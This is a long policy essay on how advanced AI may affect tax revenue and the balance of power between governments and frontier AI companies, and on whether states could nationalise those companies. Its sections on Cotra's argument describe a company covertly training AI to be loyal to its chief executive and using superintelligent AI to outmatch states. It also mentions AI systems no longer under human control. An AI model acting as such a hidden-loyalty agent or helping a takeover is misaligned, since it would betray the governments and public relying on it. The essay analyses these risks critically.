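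Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on labour could ever raise. Write α for capital's share of income and ε for how strongly people cut their work when tax takes more of their pay. In their model, which holds the capital stock fixed, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, say, this comes to 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 33% when it is 60% and 18% when it is 80%. It falls towards zero as capital's share approaches 100%. So a government could keep relying on wages for quite a long time by raising the tax rate. In the example above, it would have to tax wages at 45% instead of 30% to keep collecting 18% of national income from them after labour's share fell to 40%. The higher tax would make human workers more expensive compared with AI and give employers another reason to replace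 them.

### The American figures

Labour's share has been falling in the United States. Workers in the nonfarm business sector received 52.7% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

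AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because most of it came before companies had anything like today's models. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the bureau's figure as 63.9% at the start of 2000, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, though he saw signs of it among younger workers in some sectors and thought faster change could be very disruptive (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

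The decline since 2000 also gives a rough idea of how much revenue governments could lose. At the tax rates in the example, each percentage point of national income that moves from labour to capital reduces revenue by 0.15% of national income, so a fall of 11 points in labour's share would reduce it by about 1.7%. A government can cover a loss of that size with modest tax increases. The argument that AI will leave governments severely short of revenue depends on a much larger shift, which the figures so far do not show.

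### Moving taxes to consumption and capital

If the shift did come, governments could tax something else, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting with consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. Owners of capital pay it when they spend, and unlike a tax on investment income, it does not discourage saving. The United States collects about 25% of its national output in tax, and they roughly calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could raise the same amount. That rate is much higher than the value-added taxes of around 20% common in Europe and would make evasion more tempting, but the tax would replace all others.

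Korinek and Lockwood also see a limit to taxing consumption. In a later stage of their analysis, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, such as building more AI systems. A consumption tax does not cover these uses, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year.

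Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the first change would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear, because most rich countries already tax consumption. They also tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever economic theory recommends, and he argues that voters would demand more of these taxes if the owners of AI became enormously rich. He worries more about people who lose their occupations. He is also puzzled about why, in the later stage, AI systems would let anyone tax them if humans no longer control them.

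I find this question hard to dismiss, but a government would face an easier version of it much earlier. It can tax AI companies only if it can find their profits and collect the tax, so losing wage taxes is most dangerous for a state whose administration has already fallen behind. A state with a competent tax office can probably replace the lost revenue.

### Governments that no longer depend on their citizens

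Even if a government replaces lost tax revenue, the new source might change whom it has to please. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their people fairly well partly because they needed them. A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools and stay on good terms with those workers. If its revenue comes from AI companies' profits instead, it has less to lose by neglecting everyone else. Other writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts some countries rich in oil or minerals.

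Such a state could have a large budget and a formidable police force, and its citizens might not think it weak, but it would be weak in its dealings with the companies. If three firms each supplied 10% of a government's revenue, any of them could threaten that share by moving its profits abroad. Ministers would think carefully before regulating a firm with that kind of influence, which no single worker has ever had.

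The comparison with oil states supports part of this argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (small units of text) that AI models generate, overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share resource income when they fear a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, has shared its oil wealth widely.

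Revenue from a few companies would not by itself make a government abandon its citizens. Pensioners in rich democracies pay little tax on wages, and governments still support them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but give voters less influence, since officials would rely on AI to write and apply the laws, and that protests would lose their force if the state could predict and suppress them. That reply depends on AI replacing officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers. Where people can still vote a government out or refuse to carry out its orders, they have power over it that does not depend on their taxes.

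Economic growth can make a government richer and also more reliant on a few firms for tax revenue. Shifting taxes to consumption may not end that reliance. If most people lived on government payments, taxing their spending would mostly return the government's own money, and the rest of its revenue would have to come from the owners of capital. Spreading that ownership more widely would help, which is one reason some people propose public shares in AI companies.

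Others doubt that events would get this far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their place in society. AI companies need electricity, courts that enforce contracts and customers who can pay, so a serious breakdown of the state could slow them too. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) fears that AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but treats this as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome that would do great damage.

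Even an unlikely outcome may be worth guarding against early. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Korinek and Lockwood would at first apply such a tax only to AI services that consumers buy, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage useful investment. That version would raise less money from AI companies that sell mainly to businesses, but tax offices could practice measuring AI services and collecting from providers while those providers are still a small part of the tax base.

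## The case that power passes to AI companies

A company can gain a hold over a government without paying it any tax, if the government cannot do its work without the company's models. People who expect power to pass to the frontier AI companies usually start from this dependence, but they go on to claim quite different things. Some mean that the companies will get their way in negotiations. Others mean that the companies will make rules that everyone else has to live by, and a few think one company could defeat a state by force. These claims need different evidence:

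| Kind of power | What a company could do with it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Win concessions by threatening to withhold its models | The government cannot replace the models quickly, and cannot or will not force the company to supply them |
| Rule-making | Decide who may use advanced AI, and for what | Users cannot get a comparable model on looser terms, and no law overrides the company's rules |
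| Coercive | Resist the state by force, or threaten it | The company's AI is far ahead of anything the state can defend itself with, and the state does not act in time |

A company might win every negotiation with a ministry and still be unable to resist a police raid. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a similar distinction, dividing power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It also argues that some AI systems now hold power in their own right, whereas claims that power passes to AI companies assume that the companies stay in control of the systems they build.

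### Bargaining power

Suppose a benefits agency pays a company $20 million a year for the model that processes its claims. A rival offers an equally good model at the same price, but switching would cost $30 million in testing, retraining and delayed payments. The company can then charge almost $30 million more in total before the agency would save money by leaving. The agency's best protection is to keep a second system tested and ready, which costs money every year and looks wasteful until it is needed.

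The clearest example so far is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer recalls how Starlink kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage in Crimea so it could attack Russian ships, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink and no authority over an American company.

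Dependence can also make a government a poor regulator. *Algorithmic A-Legality* cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that governments buy surveillance and security systems from the same corporations they are supposed to hold to account. Governments often use these systems on their own citizens and don't want to publish how they work, and trade-secret law also shields the supplier from scrutiny. *Algorithmic A-Legality* also reports that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, said its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". An agency that can choose among three interchangeable frontier models could still be tied to a firm like Palantir, which supplies the software that connects models to the agency's records rather than the models themselves.

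### Rule-making power and the "technopolar" world

Bremmer calls a world in which technology companies rival states "technopolar". According to GZERO Media, influence in such a world depends more on control over data, servers and algorithms than on territory or armies. Bremmer set out the idea in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* gives his summary, which is that states have run world affairs for nearly 400 years and the internet may be ending their monopoly. He sketched three futures. Companies prevail in two of them, and in the third a technological cold war lets states take back control of a divided internet.

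By 2025 he thought the outcome was messier. AI had strengthened companies further, and they still wrote the rules of the digital world despite new European laws and American antitrust suits. But Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips, and China had brought its technology firms under control. Some of the Silicon Valley figures who once wanted to escape the state were now trying to run it, and Bremmer's main fear became a fusion of technology companies and the state. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that companies are displacing governments. If companies have to capture a government to get what they want, the government still has powers they lack, and a president who gives an executive authority over federal agencies can take it back.

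The rule-making claim is more defensible in a narrower form. A frontier company that runs its model on its own computers can decide who gets access, forbid uses that the law allows, and cut off customers who break its rules. When Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, for instance, only selected users could have it. A government that decided who could buy a powerful technology would be licensing it, and would normally have to give reasons.

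In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government regulation, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation. He thinks the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do. He also compares the roughly $3.3 billion the US government invested in nondefence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year with American private investment in AI, which exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much.

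That ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it leaves out military research and compares research spending with investment of every kind. The difference explains why the expertise is in the companies, but it is weak evidence of who would win a dispute, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year and could buy far more AI research if Congress wanted it.

Most other governments could not. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Small countries therefore probably have the least bargaining power with AI companies, though when a company refuses them, they may not be able to tell whether the decision came from the company or its home government. Segal thinks the balance of power between the government and AI companies is unsettled in the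 United States, where the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

### How one company could come to outmatch a state

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that coercive power could pass to AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can already find a huge range of flaws in important software, and developers need AI to repair them fast enough. She expects the same to happen elsewhere, with auditors using AI to catch AI-assisted fraud and police using drones to stop assassins' drones. Eventually, every country's armed forces would depend on AI for protection against other countries' forces.

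This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell models of about the same quality, since a government can use one company's model to check another's. Cotra accepts that this is the case today, but thinks it could end once AI systems match human researchers at AI research and begin to speed it up enormously. A company with a lead of a few months at that point could soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Human institutions and all other AI systems might then be unable to defend against it. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against Claude.

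She describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the government, so that the police and armed forces came to rely on one supplier. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use large numbers of superintelligent AI workers to design weapons that threatened even the American military.

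Her starting point is probably too strong as a general rule. A bank can delay large transfers and require two people to approve them, and an electricity company can keep its most important controls off the internet. These measures are slow and expensive, and they would not stop a drone, but they work reasonably well against an attacker much cleverer than the defender. A government that keeps more defences of this sort has to trust its supplier less.

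The conclusion also requires the company to turn its advantage in intelligence into an advantage in force. Cotra says only that this is plausible, and that it depends on how fast AI improves. A superhuman AI may design a weapon very quickly, but someone still has to obtain materials, build it and test it without attracting attention. Cyberattacks would be quicker because they need no factory.

### How close the competitors are

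The leading companies are still close in capability. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives Google's new model 53 points on the firm's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points lower, so a company with enough money and chips can evidently catch up quickly.

Governments also have an alternative to buying from these companies. They can run open-weight models on their own computers, and the developers cannot switch those models off. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how old the best of them are in effect. He takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it:

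| Model, on 3 December 2026 | Score | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (proprietary) | 368 | leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model, Chinese) | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 177 days |

Other estimates are broadly similar, at least on public tests. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

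A lag of even ten months hardly matters for most government work, because a model that could assess a disability claim last winter can still do it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An agency that had installed and tested a cheaper model could refuse a frontier company's terms of use or a large price rise. The agency would need its own computers, and an American agency that distrusted Chinese models would have to accept an older model.

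The lag matters more in security, because a ministry attacked with the newest model might not be safe if it defends itself with last year's. Axios reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

Open-weight models therefore limit AI companies' bargaining and rule-making power, as long as governments let people publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government recently debated banning them and decided against it. A ban might keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, but it would also make the government and everyone else more dependent on the few companies with the best proprietary models.

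None of these comparisons settles Cotra's case, because they cover only publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company preparing to outmatch a state would have good reason not to release its best model.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Like an agency that adopts AI late, a follower with a fixed delay falls further behind when progress speeds up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

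In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the strongest evidence yet that such a speed-up has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

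Forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds as a result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than the best human team in the world. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

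A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Epoch AI also finds that the best models from all companies have improved by a steady 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, although a long trend line can easily hide a change in the last few months.

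Both companies' results could be correct, since Anthropic may have got more out of AI in its research than Google has. That would make competition a less reliable check on AI companies' power, because Cotra's scenario begins with one company pulling ahead. But Google produced a model level with OpenAI's best at about the time it reported no significant acceleration, so any advantage that other companies get from automated research has not yet stopped Google from keeping up.

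If progress is 1.7 times faster, a three-month lead equals about five months of progress at the old pace, which is a commercial advantage but far short of military supremacy. Cotra's argument requires a speed-up many times larger. That could come soon if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but they also expect that China could probably steal the method for training the system behind it, and perhaps the model itself. The company would then have a rival, but a Chinese rival is unlikely to reassure the company's home government.

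### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra prefers two legal requirements to the obvious answer of keeping several companies level with one another. She doubts that anyone could arrange this balance precisely, and she thinks a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

One proposal would require companies to sell anyone access to whatever models they use internally. A company could not then keep better AI workers for itself, and the government and rival firms could defend themselves with the same model. But if the model is good at breaking into computers, the law would also let criminals buy access to it. Equal access to a model also would not guarantee equal power, because a company could comply with the rule by running ten million copies for itself and selling the use of ten thousand. It would still have a thousand times as much AI labour as all its customers combined. The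 requirement would have to cover computing power as well, or at least the price and quantity on offer.

She also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, a version of the law-following AI that others propose for government agents. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models to have a different loyalty.

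Both requirements need an outsider to check compliance, and the assessment of Anthropic shows how little outsiders can insist on. METR had unusually deep access and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic also wrote the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety policy. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, but Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To enforce Cotra's remedies, an inspector would need access that the company could not refuse and a way to show the government evidence that could not be shown to competitors.

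A reader commenting as Linch on Cotra's June essay thinks a government is much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies than to stop at inspecting them. Linch expects the executive branch would then decide which models the companies release and what values they train into them, and calls this prospect "fairly concerning" too.

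## The case that governments keep command of AI companies

People who expect governments to keep command of AI companies point out that every company's staff, equipment and money are in some country. The government there can send inspectors, freeze accounts, arrest executives or cut off a data centre's electricity without any AI of its own, provided it acts in time.

### Force and jurisdiction

The research organisation Forethought applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *AGI and World Government* (2026). The paper considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, soon had AI so powerful that the project became a de facto world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in that position. The company's government starts with far more military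 power, can monitor the company, and can seize it once the danger is clear. No authority has that kind of power over a national government, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

This comparison shows only that a government would face fewer obstacles than a company, which might still succeed. The company's government also has to recognise the danger while it can still act. The United States was slow to act on the atomic bomb, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the United States did not begin a full-scale effort until December. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, a nine-month delay would allow seven and a half years of progress at the old pace.

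Officials may want to control AI even if they doubt it is dangerous. Some writers argue that national security officials will step in once they see AI as a source of power, as American officials did with nuclear weapons and missiles. But officials also tried to control cryptography and failed. AI resembles both, because large data centres are hard to hide, like the factories that made bomb material, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. So a government could command every AI company on its territory and still fail to stop others from getting similar models.

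The argument also applies only to governments that have the company in their territory. The US government can send police to a frontier AI company, but Ukraine could not send them to the owner of Starlink. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of national output in 2024. A government in that position has to take a company's threat to leave seriously. The European Union has more power because companies want to sell there. It can fine large platforms up to 6% of their annual turnover under its Digital Services Act, but it cannot seize a model in California.

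### From contract terms to nationalisation

Governments can control a company in many ways without using force. The mildest is through contracts, where an agency buys a model only if the supplier accepts its terms on security, testing or use. This works best on suppliers that depend on government revenue. Herbst (2026) reports in *The Charter* that Palantir got about 42% of its revenue from US government customers in the second quarter of 2026, whereas government work brought in only about 1% of Anthropic's.

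A licensing system would also cover companies that sell nothing to the government. A regulator could require companies to get approval before training or releasing a very large model, much as drug companies need approval to sell a medicine. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, and Herbst notes that the United States has no federal AI law.

Export controls can work faster because the legal powers already exist. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models after the US government ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

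Governments can also issue compulsory orders. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before others. jhallard observes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the government has used such powers to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic and to build up supplies of strategic minerals, usually by making the work profitable. Laws written for factories suit AI companies fairly well because these companies now control large amounts of land, buildings, electrical capacity and computing power. Some have their own gas turbines, so cutting them off from the public grid might not stop them.

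A government's most drastic options are to take ownership of part or all of a company. Nationalisation would be expensive, since the US Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes. At their 2026 valuations of $965 billion and $850 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost about $1.8 trillion. A president might also need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

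A more drastic measure does not always give a government more control. Other shareholders can outvote a government that owns 5% of a company, whereas an export order can halt the company's foreign sales.

### Forecasts of a government takeover

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the US government would move much of the way towards nationalising AI development. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He expected some form of government AGI project, which he named "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might keep their private owners and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin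 do.

One of his reasons, which he thought might be enough on its own, was that no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also notes that a US government commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

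Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he was right that officials would soon treat frontier models as a matter of national security. But the leading companies have not merged. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and OpenAI plans to follow. A company with thousands of outside shareholders would be harder to bring into a secret government project.

Other forecasters doubted from the start that the government would take full ownership, because this would disrupt some of the country's most valuable companies and end the competition between them. They predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the government adds controls one at a time until it has as much power over the companies as it wants, without owning them. It might place inspectors in the laboratories, vet customers, approve large training runs and appoint directors.

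The events of 2026 look more like soft nationalisation than like The Project, but soft nationalisation is an easy forecast to get right, since almost any new rule counts as a step towards it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A better test of command is whether a government can make a company do something costly against its will. The June order to Anthropic passes that test. The accord that six technology leaders signed with President Trump in September 2026 promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee, but it fails the test because it was voluntary. Herbst quotes Elon Musk describing it as "just generally grading each other's homework".

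### Proposals for public shares

In 2026 politicians of very different views proposed that the American public should own part of the AI companies. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in them. In Axios' *Trump* (2026) he describes giving "pieces" to the public, which would become "a partner" in the companies. According to Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), his administration had already demanded a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel when it retired a grant to the company, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid. Wilkins and Tucker count more than two dozen such deals and, though they favour public ownership, complain that the public had almost no say in them.

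On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says a seven-member commission would use the voting rights to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass anything. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is misleading, because the fund would bear half of any fall in the shares' value, even though it had paid nothing for its stake.

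In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and proposed that other AI companies do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told Sanders that he wanted the public to have shares but could not support 50%. CTV News reports that Anthropic has instead suggested taxing the AI sector and paying Americans a "digital dividend".

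The table compares the proposals, using OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the companies, and his assumption that the fund pays out 5% of its value each year. It divides the payments among 340 million people.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person | Loss to the public if shares fell 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | about $6 | $0.85 billion |
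| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | about $100 | $14 billion |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | about $1,000 | $140 billion |

The last column matters because a government that holds shares loses money when it delays a dangerous model. A loss of $850 million would hardly influence a government that spends trillions of dollars a year, but $140 billion might, and people who received $1,000 a year might side with the companies. A stake large enough to give the public real control would therefore also give the government the strongest reason not to use it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

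None of these proposals appears to have produced a public stake in a frontier AI company by December 2026. In October Trump announced that taxpayers would receive 40% of a new shipyard run by a subsidiary of Anduril, a defence company, but Herbst could not find out how the stake would work or whether it came with any say in the business.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would consider full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed financially, as InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) ("If the AI bubble bursts") reports. They think the companies would still be valuable to society. The government could also buy them much more cheaply then, though a collapse in their market value might mean they had become less important to control.

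### When the state and the companies strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel think it is too simple to treat governments and AI companies as rivals in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, as this section has done so far. They distinguish four relationships, because either side can strengthen or weaken the other. Their example of a state weakening companies is the EU's rules, and their example of a company weakening a state is Russian operatives' use of Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections. In their other two examples, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, strengthens its state, and the Trump administration of early 2025 strengthened American companies. The four categories are useful for sorting single events, but Singh and Reuel don't measure how much power anyone gained, and many dealings strengthen both sides at once.

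The American government and SpaceX depend on each other for launches and revenue. According to Herbst, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 big national-security launches in 2025 and got about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies. Herbst also reports that the defence secretary named Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, to help lead a Pentagon technology project, although both men's companies are Pentagon contractors. It is hard to say who is in command when the two sides are this entangled. The people most likely to lose are outsiders, including competitors, taxpayers and legislators who want to know what the government has bought.

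Foreign customers may also object. Quartz points out that if Washington owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic, allies might distrust American AI the way the United States distrusted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The companies could therefore lose business abroad if they entered a partnership that gave the American government more power at home.

A state can take back power it has shared with a company, but doing so may take a long time. The British East India Company began as a trading company with a royal charter, and by 1803 its army was about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament spent decades trying to control the company, and the Crown took over the rule of India from it only after the uprising of 1857.

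### The United States and China

China's government directs its AI companies much more openly than the American government does. Regulations from 2023 require the output of generative AI to conform to "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of the Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. Singh and Reuel cite reports that hundreds of products and government services already use DeepSeek's models, including some in surveillance, and that the company's technology may have military uses. The government also gains prestige by presenting DeepSeek's success as proof that China can compete despite American restrictions on chips. These reports show that the company serves the state's aims, but widespread adoption is not evidence that government services improved.

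American policy has been much less steady. In early 2025 Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI safety and backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and other companies to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. By June 2026 his administration was restricting Anthropic's models and had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. In September Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", but two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the companies' leaders.

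The biggest difference between the United States and China may be what a company can do when it disagrees with the government. Anthropic could quarrel publicly with the Pentagon and still prepare to sell shares. American companies can also go to court and try to change who governs. Three political networks with AI backing raised more than $300 million in 2026, according to a count cited by Herbst. Chinese companies have no comparable way to resist the Communist Party. Beijing's command of its AI companies is therefore more secure than Washington's, but American companies' freedom to resist also protects the public from a government that gives bad orders.

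### What a government would get if it seized a company

Suppose a government paid $900 billion for an AI company, and then half the researchers resigned and the foreign customers left. The government would still have the chips, the data centres and the latest model. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the company would soon lose its lead. Knowing this, its managers might not take a threat of seizure very seriously.

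This protection will weaken if AI does more of the research. A government that seized a company with a largely automated laboratory would not need most of its researchers, as long as the AI would work for its new owners. Automation that could help a company get ahead of its competitors would therefore also make the company easier to seize intact.

Owning a company would not give officials the expertise to run it. An agency might order the company to remove a dangerous ability from a model and then have to ask the company's engineers whether the ability was gone. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. A government with a seat on the board could demand such information but would still need staff who could interpret it.

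A government with the expertise might be more dangerous than the company. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both government control and ownership, and argues that people call for central control after every major technological revolution. Aschenbrenner argues that democratic governments already have overwhelming military power, and that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept that power in check for centuries. That argument is weaker if the government's new project produces AI agents that can replace the generals.

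*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it proves unsafe. That could be hard for a government that had spent trillions of dollars and told voters it was in a race with China. Forethought would prefer several democratic countries to run the project together, with fixed voting shares and an agreement they would have to renegotiate after some years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But the United States would have to let foreign governments vote on what its most powerful companies did, and it has little reason to agree while it thinks it can command those companies alone.

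## The case that institutions limit what AI can change

Sceptics doubt that AI will change as much as others expect, whether by strengthening governments, weakening them or empowering companies. They argue that governments seldom lack analysis. Officials often know what they should do, but they also need legal authority, money, the consent of several other offices and a working computer system. AI makes the analysis easier but doesn't provide the other things they need.

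### A permit that takes 100 days

Suppose a building permit takes 100 days. The permit office's staff work on it for 10 days. The public then has 30 days to read the plans and object, the fire and water departments take 40 days to approve them, and neighbours have 20 days to appeal. If AI makes the permit staff ten times faster, their work takes 1 day and the permit takes 91. Even if AI did their work instantly, the permit would still take 90 days because of the other steps.

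Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes, a limit that computer designers know as Amdahl's law. If staff work takes a share w of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, the new total is (1 − w) + w / k of the old one. If w is 10%, AI can't save more than a tenth of the total time, however large k is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI usually speeds up the wrong part of a process. Earlier technologies have already made most of the available savings in the tasks AI takes on, they say, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files. But retirees will wait almost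 as long as before if someone still has to fetch the paper originals from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania.

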